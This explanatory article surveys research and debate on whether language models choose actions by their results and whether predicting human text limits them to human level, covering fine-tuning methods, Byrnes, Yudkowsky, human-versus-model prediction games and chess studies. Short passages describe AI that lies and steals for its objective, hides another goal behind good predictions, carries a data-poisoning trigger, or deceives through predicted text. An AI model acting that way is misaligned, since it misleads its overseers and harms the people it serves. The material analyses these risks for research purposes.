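# Consequentialist behaviour and the human-level limit in pretrained and fine-tuned language models

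## What pretraining and fine-tuning do, and what counts as consequentialist behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. The result is called a base model. Any further training is called fine-tuning or post-training, whether it trains the model to imitate chosen examples or rewards it for good outputs.

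Researchers disagree about two properties of language models. One is consequentialist behaviour, which means choosing actions for their expected results and changing them when the expected results change. (Consequentialist theories of ethics are a separate topic.) The other is a supposed human-level limit, which would keep any model that has only learned to predict human text from much exceeding the ability of the people who wrote it. The disputes are connected because a system that copies people might be limited to what some person has already done, while a system that searches for actions that work need not be.

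### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, take the opening "So long and thanks for" as their running example. With the vocabulary cut down to four words, the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training compares these numbers with the word that really comes next. The loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. If the text goes on with "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it goes on with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. Over a passage of T predictions the loss is the average:

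L = (1/T) Σ −log p(true next token | all the tokens before it)

A procedure called gradient descent then shifts the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) slightly in the direction that lowers L, and the cycle repeats across the whole corpus. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

This loss favours a model that matches the frequencies in its training text, including how often people make mistakes. Suppose nine in ten of the pages containing some sum give the correct answer and one in ten gives a particular wrong one, with nothing earlier on the page to show which kind of page it is. A model that assigns probability 0.9 to the correct answer and 0.1 to the wrong one has an average loss of about 0.33. A model that assigns 0.99 to the correct answer and 0.01 to the wrong one would be right more often than the pages are, but its average loss is higher,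 at about 0.47.

The model's predictions during training also have no effect on the text it receives next. At every position it receives the true preceding text, whatever it predicted earlier, a practice that Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. If it gets the fifth word wrong, it still predicts the sixth from the correct first five. A pretrained model learns about the results of actions only from text that describes what people did and what happened afterward.

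Generating text is different. A program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text and repeats. Now each token does affect the ones that follow. The program usually has a setting called temperature, written τ, which decides how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. The network first produces a raw score u for each token, and the probability of token i is

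p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

so that dividing by a small τ stretches the gaps between scores. Jurafsky and Martin work this out for their four words:

| Next word | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.24 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.23 |

As τ approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token, which makes its prose generic and repetitive. But a low temperature helps with the sum. At τ = 0.5, the model that split its probability 0.9 to 0.1 gives the wrong answer only about once in 80 draws, which is less often than the pages it learned from, with no change to its weights. This works only if the right answer is already the most likely one. Where most writers are wrong, a low temperature makes the model wrong more often.

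### Three kinds of fine-tuning

A base model continues text, which is often a poor way to answer a request. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, reproduce some failures from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. One prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the model wrote a similar request about the theory of gravity. Another asked for a French translation of "The small dog", and the model wrote that the small dog crossed the road. Both are reasonable guesses at what might come next on a web page.

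Supervised fine-tuning repairs much of this with the same loss as pretraining and a much smaller, carefully chosen set of texts. One such set is Aya, a multilingual collection for which some 3,000 volunteers wrote about 204,000 pairs of instruction and response. In one pair, the instruction is a question in French about who wrote the book *La Sagouine*, and the response is that Antonine Maillet wrote it in 1971, with a line about her other work. Training raises the probability of each token of that response, given the question, so the model is still learning to imitate, but from more carefully chosen authors. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives an example of the effect: given the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the fine-tuned model Tülu 3 405B replies with a complete sentence about George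 W. Bush and adds the dates of his two terms.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters first compare replies that a model has produced. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the prompt is a question about whether garlic, as a natural antibiotic, helps with colds. One reply is that it can help but may make you stink. The other is that garlic may be one of the best natural antibiotics, so it would probably help. A rater prefers the first. A separate network, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score replies as the raters would. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable.

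Jurafsky and Martin point out that raters do not need to know how to produce what they judge; they only need an opinion about the end result. Raters can therefore reward better replies than they could have written, but only to the extent that they can tell the replies are better.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with an automatic check. Suppose the model is asked for 17 × 24 and writes eight worked solutions, three of which end in 408. A program compares each final line with the stored answer and gives those three a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0. Training then makes the tokens of the three correct solutions more probable and those of the other five less probable. Because the program checks only the final line, a muddled derivation that ends in 408 gets the same reward as a clean one. For a programming task, the check is usually a set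 of tests that the model's code must pass. No one has to write a model solution or read the working.

RLHF and RLVR both apply the training signal to text that the model itself generated. *Post-training* (Mueller and Gao, 2026), a set of lecture slides from Boston University, describes reinforcement learning as "learning via experience, rather than via copying training data". An early token in a solution affects the final score by changing the rest of the attempt, which cannot happen under teacher forcing. Whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably is a separate question. Course slides from Georgia Tech list "emergent reasoning capabilities" among the products of pretraining. They leave reliable instruction-following, consistent helpfulness, refusal of harmful requests and factual grounding to fine-tuning, and these are all skills that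 people already have.

### Choosing by results

*Where do you get your capabilities from?*, an essay on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, defines consequentialist behaviour as considering what different actions would lead to and searching among them for one that works. For example, you move a chair in order to sit on it, and you usually wouldn't have moved it if you had expected it to break. A system that behaves this way needs some model of the world to forecast results, and its choice has to depend on the forecast. A chess engine meets both requirements, but its model covers only the game of chess. The worry about more general systems is that they might use anything in the world as a means to an end.

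The essay itself uses the word much more broadly, counting evolution (though an inefficient example), gradient descent and classical reinforcement learning as consequentialists. In the discussion below it, a commenter objected that on this usage an agent that drops a habit after pain and keeps it after pleasure would qualify, even if it acted purely on reflex. This is a good objection because it distinguishes a process that selects based on results from a system that does so itself.

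Suppose a model writes emails to a landlord on a tenant's behalf, and the landlord lowers the rent. Someone who sees only the emails cannot tell which of several processes produced them. The model may have imitated a shrewd tenant of the kind that appears in its training text, adopting that character's aims as well. It may have chosen its actions by their predicted results, forecasting how the landlord would respond to different emails and sending the one most likely to succeed. Or earlier training may have rewarded thousands of emails that got rents lowered, leaving the model with a habit of mentioning a cheaper flat nearby. In that last case, the selection took place during training, and the model does no forecasting when it writes the emails.

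Changing the facts helps to tell these apart. If the prompt says that this landlord throws away any letter that mentions another flat, a model that selects by results stops mentioning one, while a model with only the habit continues. A model playing a character is harder to identify, because a real tenant would also heed the warning, and so would a good imitation of one. To predict what a purposeful person does in a situation that no training text covers, a model seems to need something close to that person's own reasoning. The purpose still belongs to the character, and the same model will write the landlord's side just as readily. This matters for what the model does under a different prompt, but less for the effect on the landlord, who gets the same letter either way.

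RLHF, as OpenAI applied it to ChatGPT, is less tied to results than its name suggests. *Where do you get your capabilities from?* points out that raters read a piece of advice and judged from what they already knew whether it would do harm, rather than following it and watching what happened. The reward therefore depended on a person's prediction of the results. When an RLVR check runs a program, the reward depends on an actual result, though a narrow one, which is whether the tests pass.

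Some writers use a weaker notion than long-range goal pursuit. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "motivation" for any pattern in a model that favours actions it believes will lead to some X, where X can be as small as a closing bracket after an opening one. The term is meant to help predict outputs from inputs. It does not imply that the network contains parts corresponding to beliefs or motivations. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) compares behavioural accounts, which attribute goals wherever doing so helps to predict a system, with mechanistic accounts, which look for goals as distinct states of the model. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if that is right, researchers can still observe whether a model changes its action when the expected result changes.

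### Five routes to goal-directed behaviour

A language model outputs only text, which becomes an action when, for example, a program runs the commands the model writes or a person takes its advice. Goal-directed behaviour could then arise in at least five ways.

1. Imitation. The model continues a text in which someone pursues a goal, and so writes what that person would do. This route needs nothing beyond pretraining. The risk depends on whom the model imitates, and imitation alone should not produce moves cleverer than that person's.
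2. Conditioning on an outcome. The prompt states a result and leaves the action blank: at 8 pm the bridge reopened, because at 7 pm the engineers ____. Filling the gap yields an action that fits the result. By itself this makes the model an adviser, and somebody else has to act on the advice.
3. Planning in the service of prediction. A predictor with limited capacity has to settle what to compute and what to keep for later. If weighing the results of those internal choices lowers the loss, gradient descent will tend to favour networks that do it, and the habit may carry over to other matters in ways nobody foresaw.
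4. Fine-tuning by reward. Reinforcement learning may strengthen any of the patterns above, for instance by settling the model into the role of an agent that scores well. It may also build goal-directed behaviour from nothing.
5. An outer loop. A program around the model asks it to predict the results of many candidate actions and carries out the best one. The selection happens in the program, and the model's weights stay as they were.

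Planning in the service of prediction is the most speculative of these. The argument for it shows at most that such machinery could exist and would improve prediction. Nobody has established when it would appear or described in detail how a real network would implement it. It is also the most troubling, because a network that had come to pursue some other goal might keep predicting well because doing so served that goal, and tests of its predictions would not reveal this. Rewards and outer loops are much more ordinary. Developers have a commercial reason to use both, since each can make a model more capable than imitation does.

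The list is incomplete, and real systems mix the routes. A stranger possibility is that a saboteur could publish code repositories containing working exploits, each preceded by a stretch of text sampled from a model at low temperature. People rarely write such text, so a model trained on the repositories might start to imitate the attack only after a long run of its own output.

### Three meanings of "human level"

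A model can reach human level in one sense but not in another. It predicts at human level if it guesses the next token as well as a person who has read the same preceding text. It writes at human level if its text is as good as what people write, with equally sound proofs and arguments. It performs a task at human level if it succeeds as often as a skilled person would, using whatever tools and attempts the task allows.

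Being good at one of these does not guarantee being good at another. A fine novelist may be bad at guessing the next word of a stranger's letter, because the novelist doesn't know what the stranger meant to say. A model whose single answers are mediocre may still complete a programming task if an outer loop lets it try a hundred times and keeps the version that passes the tests. Good performance also doesn't show whether a model is consequentialist. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) starts from a model that can write code and summaries at a human level, and adds that nobody knows what it is doing internally to achieve this.

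The human-level limit also depends on which humans the model is compared with. *Where do you get your capabilities from?* allows that imitation might match the top people in every field at once but doubts that it can go far beyond them, though others dispute this. Because no single person has ever been that good at everything, a model could stay within the limit set by the people who wrote its training data and still be more capable overall than any one of them.

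To what extent do language models choose actions based on their expected results? Does training to predict human text keep a model's ability near human level until fine-tuning raises it?

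## The argument that predicting human text stops at human level

The argument for a human-level limit starts from the fact that people wrote nearly all of the text a pretrained model learns from. On this view, predicting what a person will write requires no ability that the person lacks, because the model could do whatever the person did. Once a model matches the people who wrote its training text, better prediction no longer requires more ability, so the model's ability should level off near theirs.

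The LessWrong essay *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* illustrates this argument with two examples before rejecting it. Nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it can't appear in the training text, and a model can predict that text well without knowing the genome. Proofs beyond every living mathematician are also absent from the text, so a model doesn't need them to predict it either.

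Most of the dispute is about the claim that predicting a person takes no more ability than the person has. A newer version of the argument doesn't depend on that claim.

### Two ways to do something impressive

The newer version comes from Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI modelled on the human brain. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, he asks how an AI could found a company and run it for years, or invent a new scientific paradigm. An AI that picked its actions at random would almost never succeed, so something has to explain how it finds the actions that work.

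Byrnes claims that only two explanations work in practice, consequentialism and imitation. In imitation, developers train the system to predict what a skilled person would do in many situations, and the system then does what it predicts.

Steven Byrnes thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation. He doesn't count fine-tuning by reward as imitation, but he thinks it has added little. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* covers it under the heading of a "thin layer" of consequentialism. Researchers can test how much fine-tuning has added by comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions.

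The last step of the argument is that imitation doesn't take a system far past its data, whereas humans got very far past theirs. Human brains have the same design as in Pleistocene Africa, yet our ancestors invented language, science and industry without anyone supplying them with training data. Byrnes credits this to reinforcement learning and planning inside the brain. He concludes that language models will either keep relying on imitation and never reach superintelligence, in which case some other kind of AI eventually will, or be changed to draw fully on consequentialism. He expects the first. In both cases he expects the resulting AI to be ruthless, because a system that searches for whatever achieves its objective will lie and steal when that helps, unless its designers find a way to prevent it.

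If he is right, a model could far surpass human level only by becoming consequentialist, so the disputes about human level and consequentialism are one dispute.

Byrnes also thinks that language models imitate in a way that people can't. His earlier essay *Foom & Doom 2* calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A pretrained model that predicts a certain word in some context will also output that word there, with no further step. But when you hear someone speak, you receive sounds, and nothing automatically converts them into the commands you have to send to your larynx to say the same thing.

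### The sealed box

To illustrate getting past the data, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world to act in. After they have run for the equivalent of thousands of years, we open the box and look for new sciences and technologies like those people produced over a similar period. He thinks language models as we know them could not produce any.

The new knowledge might be stored in the context window, the text that a model can read at one time, as textbooks on every field invented since the box closed. Byrnes doubts this would work, because he thinks models perform badly with a large set of interrelated ideas that is far from anything in their weights. Alternatively, the box might contain a mechanism that updates the weights, which would need a rule for selecting the new ideas to keep. If the rule is to keep whatever seems right, errors compound over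 the centuries and the whole system goes badly wrong. So he thinks the rule has to select ideas by their results, and that after enough centuries of this the influence of pretraining would become negligible.

A good reply from one commenter is that people would make progress in the box, so models that would not are poor imitations of people. Their failure would be a fault in those particular models and wouldn't show that learning by imitation has a ceiling. A perfect imitator of people would invent writing, because people did. It would be as consequentialist as people are and might share their scruples.

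Byrnes answered that imitation captures a person at one moment and misses how the person changes. A model can imitate someone as they are today, and it can imitate them as they are after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. If a model is trained on the diaries of a thousand people who each spent a month on the subject, Byrnes expects it to learn category theory and the usual beginners' misconceptions, but not the general process by which people make sense of something new.

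Byrnes draws a comparison with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. A network shown many snapshots of AlphaZero's progress from beginner to grandmaster, at about 2500 on the Elo rating scale, can learn to play like any of them. Byrnes doubts that the network, with its own weights frozen, could continue the series to 3500, far above any human player, because AlphaZero improved by changing its weights over millions of games.

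In his follow-up essay, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), Byrnes describes a test in which a model is trained on text without any linear algebra, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked to go beyond them. He predicts that it would fail. A network passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and Byrnes thinks linear algebra has more steps that must be understood in order, such as matrix multiplication before eigenvectors, than a network has layers.

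A commenter objected that the model can write an explanation of matrices, reread it and build on it, adding as many steps as fit in its context. Byrnes replied that these notes are just more textbook material, which a network with unchanged weights has to interpret from scratch at every token, while a person's notes help because the person has been learning in the meantime. The commenter still thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and added that automating AI research may not require anything as deep as a new linear algebra.

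According to Byrnes, nobody had run the test, so the disagreement rests on competing guesses about what layers and notes can do. Even if he is right, the box supports only the claim that models could not keep founding new fields for centuries without human input, which is a narrower limit than the one he is usually read as defending. A model with that limit could still outdo every living mathematician on questions that existing concepts can express.

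It is also hard to show that his list of two explanations is complete. When readers asked how he knew there were no others, he conceded that conventional programming can do impressive things too, but said he would have heard of people working on any other plausible route to superintelligence. As a counterexample, one commenter suggested that people revise their beliefs whenever something surprises them, which is neither imitation nor a choice made for its results. Learning to predict the world may be a better example. A model trained on thousands of laboratory reports learns something about how chemists write, but also what happens when certain chemicals mix.

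### Text as a record of the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues against the human-level limit in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) on the grounds that predicting text can be harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list, he observes, in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list only had to choose the primes and multiply them. But a model predicts text from left to right, so it has to factor the product to predict the primes. Similarly, if a page gives a hash (a code that is easy to compute from a text but very hard to reverse) followed by the original text, the model has to reverse the hash to predict the text.

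Predicting ordinary text is also often harder than writing it. Scientists run an experiment because they can't predict how it will come out, but a model that reads the paper has to predict the results section. A news story may report an event that nobody could have foreseen. A writer may spend an hour on a rap verse, while the model gets one pass through its layers to predict each token.

Yudkowsky applies this even to mistakes. Anyone can make a mistake without trying, but predicting exactly which mistake you will make takes someone who knows you very well. If that person played you on stage, she would make your mistakes at the right moments, but that wouldn't mean she was as error-prone as you.

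The essay evidently met a need. One commenter, BabyBeluga, described skilled Google engineers who believed that a model trained on the internet's human-level text could not exceed human level, until they heard the hash example. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* is a newsletter piece that makes the same case, and its writer admits to having been confused about it for a long time.

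*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* uses chess as an example. Stockfish is a chess program that plays far better than any person, and the internet holds many records of games between copies of it. A model predicts the moves in those records better if it can work out what Stockfish would play, even if a person typed the game onto a website. The essay suggests imagining that the universe wrote the internet, with people as the part of it that touches the keyboard. It claims only that human authorship doesn't rule out a language model learning to play this well, and it allows that the network might be unable to hold a good chess engine.

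A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay called titotal imagined a model trained on text that contained no engine games. Titotal argued that the model would learn to play human chess, perhaps brilliantly, but that Stockfish would still easily beat it. This seems right about chess, but it depends on removing engine games from the training data, and nobody cleans internet text that way.

Tom Shlomi replied that text often gives an outcome before the events that led to it. A game record may name the winner in its heading, and a model that has learned from such records can continue a heading in which White wins. Suppose that in some position human players find an excellent move 20 per cent of the time and win 70 per cent of those games, and that they win half of the games in which they play something else. Among the games that White won, the excellent move appears in

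0.14 / (0.14 + 0.40) ≈ 26 per cent.

So the heading raises the model's play above its average author's by a modest amount at each move. Shlomi thought that a good enough predictor could reach superhuman play this way. titotal answered that it would still be matching patterns in human games. The formula partly supports titotal, because a move that starts with zero probability stays at zero however strong it is. To find that move, the network would need to have learned something about chess that the games illustrate but don't contain.

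Sampling at a low temperature is a more ordinary way for a model to outperform the people whose text it learned from, as in the earlier example of the sum. A commenter on the GPT-N essay believed that a similar effect lets the weaker Maia chess networks, which learn from human games at a fixed rating, play well above that rating.

### How much the extra ability is worth

Granting that superhuman abilities would improve prediction, how strongly does training push a model toward them? Take the list of factors and suppose that the primes have 20 digits. There are about 2 × 10¹⁸ primes of that length. A model that can recognise primes but can't factor has to spread its probability over roughly all of them, so its loss on the first prime, using base-2 logarithms, is about

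log₂(2 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61 bits.

(With natural logarithms the figure is about 42.) A model that can factor pays almost nothing. If one such line occurs per billion tokens, the ability to factor reduces the average loss by

61 / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000006 bits per token.

As Yudkowsky says, training does give a model an incentive to exceed human level, but the incentive is tiny. If better knowledge of grammar and common facts could still save a hundredth of a bit per token, it would reduce the loss more than 160,000 times as much. A network has limited capacity, and training will tend to use it where it reduces the loss most.

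It also matters whether the network can learn to factor gradually. A model that guesses all 20 digits blindly has a loss of about 66 bits, and it can easily learn that a large prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, which reduces the loss by 1.3 bits. After that, there is no obvious intermediate skill to learn. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it is badly suited to finding a skill that reduces the loss only when complete. Ordinary software factors a 40-digit number in well under a second, but the network has no room to write out intermediate steps. The list goes straight from the product to the prime, so the network would have to find the factor before writing its first digit.

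Chess is more favourable than factoring on both counts. Each small improvement in play makes the moves in an engine game slightly easier to predict. Engine games are probably also much more common than lists of factors. If one appears per million tokens and full engine strength would save 40 bits on it, the gain is 0.00004 bits per token, about 650 times the gain from factoring. That is still small, but a large enough network might eventually learn to play at that strength.

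Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, made a related point in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. Playing perfectly requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But if a trained player wins 33 per cent of its games, the rate expected from picking at random, you can't infer anything interesting about it from the difficulty of perfect play. Real language models are also far from predicting text perfectly. Christiano agreed that a model close to perfect would be much smarter than any person, but he expected AI to transform the world well before then.

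For models short of that point, Christiano thought the important question was whether a model's most useful thinking happens in the computation it does to predict what a person would say, or in the predicted text itself. You could ask a model directly how a news story will turn out, or have it predict the text of a person reasoning about the story step by step. If the second gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps of human thought, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons as they do in people. Christiano expected a mixture, since a model also has much tacit knowledge that people lack. I think this is the most useful way to put the question, because experiments can answer it.

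Jan Kulveit, another commenter, rejected Yudkowsky's claim that the model's task is harder than being a human. Brains also predict what their senses will report, and with unlimited resources that task has no ceiling either. For example, a friend of his analysed particle collisions for the paper that announced the Higgs boson, so a human brain ended up predicting the output of the Large Hadron Collider. Kulveit thinks the real constraint on both people and models is how to allocate limited computation. Often the way to predict someone's systematic error with the least computation is to repeat the same faulty reasoning. Random errors are unpredictable, so a model would waste capacity by trying to predict them. This revives part of the original argument, because a predictor with limited computation may do best by imitating people, even though it doesn't have to.

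When LessWrong users later reviewed *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, some still thought its comparison with being a human was an invalid step. The essay's defenders read it as making a smaller claim, that the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. None of these replies refutes that claim. One reviewer added that the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because developers were using synthetic data, RLHF and other methods on top of prediction. This is a fair point about products, but it doesn't settle how much of their ability comes from pretraining.

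### Which author the model writes as

A model may have an ability that never appears in its output. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* quotes *Simulators* (2022), in which the pseudonymous writer janus describes the training objective as conditional inference over the training distribution. This means that the model uses the text so far to infer what kind of document it is reading, then continues it as such documents usually continue. janus calls these models simulators because sampling one token after another simulates the process that the model has inferred.

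Suppose that half the arithmetic worksheets in the training text come from careful pupils, who get 99 per cent of their sums right, and half from careless ones, who get 60 per cent right. Suppose also that the model can do every sum. If a worksheet begins with three correct answers, the pupil is careful with a probability of about 82 per cent, and a well-calibrated model gives the correct answer to the next sum a probability of 92 per cent. If two of the first three answers are wrong, the pupil is almost certainly careless, and that probability drops to 60 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the model will then get two sums in five wrong, because a model that always wrote the right answer would be a worse predictor.

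So a better predictor will more accurately continue a mediocre essay in a mediocre way. Poor output from a base model is therefore weak evidence of poor ability, since the prompt may just have looked like the work of a poor author. A lower temperature helps with the worksheet, but it can't make a mediocre essay brilliant.

A prompt that implies a better author may get better text from a model, but probably only if it excludes worse authors who could have written the same words. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* proposed opening with a statement that what follows is an extensively verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Cranks, novelists and people making jokes also write such statements. Unless the prompt rules them out, the most likely continuation is a bad proof in a confident tone, even if the model is strong enough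 to write a valid one.

If the prompt does rule them out, with a convincing journal page and a date some decades ahead, the model has to infer who could have written such a proof. The more the text exceeds what people can do, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as a central danger in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. A model that predicts the work of a future AI may also predict that AI's aims, and if the AI wants to deceive its readers, an accurate prediction of its proof could contain the deception. They recommend prompts that make a human author likely, which they call the safest known way to get "human-level and slightly superhuman capabilities" out of such models. Their method is therefore limited to near human level because predicting more capable authors may be unsafe, though the network itself may be capable of more.

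## Pretrained models measured against the people they learned from

Researchers can settle part of this argument by training a model only to predict what people produce, then comparing its scores with people's on the same task. The model might beat the average person but lose to the best one. Or it might beat every individual but do no better than the same people would have done by voting or pooling what they know.

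### Guessing the next token

The most direct comparison uses next-token prediction, the task models are pretrained on. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) built a website where players saw the start of a random passage of web text, guessed the most likely next token, saw the right answer and guessed again. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses, and 29 per cent were right. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, scored 56 per cent on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, about 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3, did better than every player.

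Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26 and 32 per cent. Some of the gap between people and models may come from tokens that split words in ways people find unnatural. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, about 62 per cent of the total, the gap shrank considerably. But this filter also removes many rare names, which a model has often read and most people haven't, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the way words are split.

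A single guess also doesn't capture everything that training rewards, because the loss depends on the probability a model gives to the true token. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. So in a second game, 54 people saw two candidates, one from the original page and one that the small model GPT-2-small had generated, and said how likely each was to be the real one. These answers give ratios, and ratios are enough. If a person considers token x to be r(x) times as likely as the true token, the person's probability for the true token is

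h(true token) = 1 / Σ r(x)

with the sum taken over the whole vocabulary. Take the four-word vocabulary from the earlier example and suppose the text goes on with "all". Someone who thinks "the" is 0.75 times as likely, "your" 0.34 times and "that" 0.18 times has in effect given "all" a probability of 1/2.27, or 0.44. To avoid asking thousands of questions about every passage, the researchers drew the alternatives from GPT-2-small and weighted the answers to correct for this.

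People did worse than GPT-2-small in this game too, but the evidence is weaker. It covers only 120 passages, players had to choose from eleven fixed probabilities, and some found the scoring confusing. The method also heavily penalises overconfident players, and Shlegeris and colleagues think this probably explains part of the poor human score.

An earlier estimate favoured people, putting human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a predictor is choosing between. Shlegeris and colleagues reject the human figure because it came from fitting a curve to ratings of how human some sentences sounded and extending it far beyond the data. They put more trust in a study based on a podcast transcript, in which 50 people scored 28 per cent and GPT-2 scored 36 per cent.

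So small models were already better than individual people at predicting text, although GPT-2 wrote much less coherently than a person. Predicting and writing are different skills, and predicting web pages often takes more general knowledge than one person can remember. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cites the result but adds that it may mostly reflect this knowledge, and that a good next-token predictor may still be bad at planning. The study that compared people with models also did not score people voting together.

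### Chess players below a rating cap

Chess allows a fairer test of skill because the players' ratings are known. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained separate networks on games from Lichess, a free chess website, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model outperforms the best of the people who produced its data.

Each network had 50 million weights and learned only to predict the next character in a game record such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". It was not given the rules, the board or the players' ratings. The result comes at the end of each record, so the researchers couldn't use Tom Shlomi's trick of asking the model to continue a game that White wins. They rated each network on 300 games against weak settings of Stockfish, and a network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

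At a temperature of 0.001, where a network almost always plays its most probable move, the network with the 1000 cap reached a rating of about 1450 and the one with the 1300 cap reached about 1500. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93 per cent against one rated 1000. The network with the 1500 cap did not exceed its cap. At a temperature of 1, the networks with the 1000 and 1300 caps did not exceed theirs either.

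The failure at a temperature of 1 follows from a short proof. Suppose that k players are equally likely to have produced the move in any position, and that the model has learned the frequencies of their moves perfectly. Its moves are then a random draw from all of theirs, and its expected reward R is their average:

R(model) = (1/k) Σ R(player i) ≤ R(best player)

A model that imitates its players perfectly performs at their average level, which can't exceed that of the best player. Lowering the temperature τ gets around this limit by changing how often the model plays each move. Each move's probability is raised to the power 1/τ, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. The table shows how often a model plays the best move in two positions. In the first, players find the best move 40 per cent of the time and make each of three different errors 20 per cent of the time. In the second, they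 find it just as often, but everyone who misses it makes the same error.

| Temperature | Three different errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Sampling at low temperature therefore works like a vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can beat its best source at low temperature if and only if it would beat that source by always choosing the most probable move. They also prove that this happens when the data come from one expert who makes random mistakes, or from several experts who each play perfectly in some positions and guess in the rest.

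A model can outplay the people it learned from even when each of them usually gets a position wrong. Suppose two players each find the best move 40 per cent of the time, but one otherwise blunders with a knight and the other with a bishop. At low temperature, a model of either player alone would always blunder. A model of both gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.3, so it would always play the best move.

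To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the network with the 1000 cap had played against Stockfish. At each move, they compared its low-temperature choice with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1. The chance of winning, as evaluated by Stockfish, averaged 37.8 per cent after the sampled moves and 40.0 per cent after the low-temperature choice. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 per cent. Much of the gain came from a few positions where the chance of winning rose by more than five percentage points.

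Small gains like this add up over a game. These games lasted about 38 moves on average. A player who blunders on one move in 20 finishes a 38-move game without a blunder only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a player who blunders on one move in 50.

Zhang and colleagues think the network with the 1500 cap failed because its data were less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like someone rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like an error-prone player rated 2000. The researchers found that players' choices in common positions varied less as the cap rose. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the measurement covers mainly openings and endgames. Alternatively, a network of this size, playing without a board, may be unable to get much beyond 1500 whatever data it learns from. All three networks were the same size, so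 the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The two successful networks beat the best players in their training data but were still far below strong human players. They also didn't clearly beat the players in their training data as a group, because the proposed mechanism is a vote among those players. Zhang and colleagues state that the effect gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. The effect isn't limited to chess, as they also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to reading questions about Wikipedia articles.

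### Combining what different people know

Voting is only one way for a model to do better than its sources. A follow-up study, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes three ways. In skill denoising, the model cancels out errors that differ from person to person, as in chess. In skill selection, it takes each answer from the people who know the subject. In skill generalisation, it combines facts from different people to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

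They tested each with a made-up world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. All the names were fictional, so the model couldn't know anything about this world from pretraining. Each simulated expert believed some of the facts and false versions of others, and wrote short paragraphs about these beliefs. The researchers then trained a pretrained GPT-2 on the paragraphs by ordinary next-token prediction and asked it to complete statements of fact.

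In the denoising experiment, every expert knew the same share of the facts, and their errors were independent. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, the model got more than 80 per cent right at low temperature. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer and the other 80 give many different wrong ones, so the right answer is usually the most common. Denoising therefore needs many sources whose errors are unrelated.

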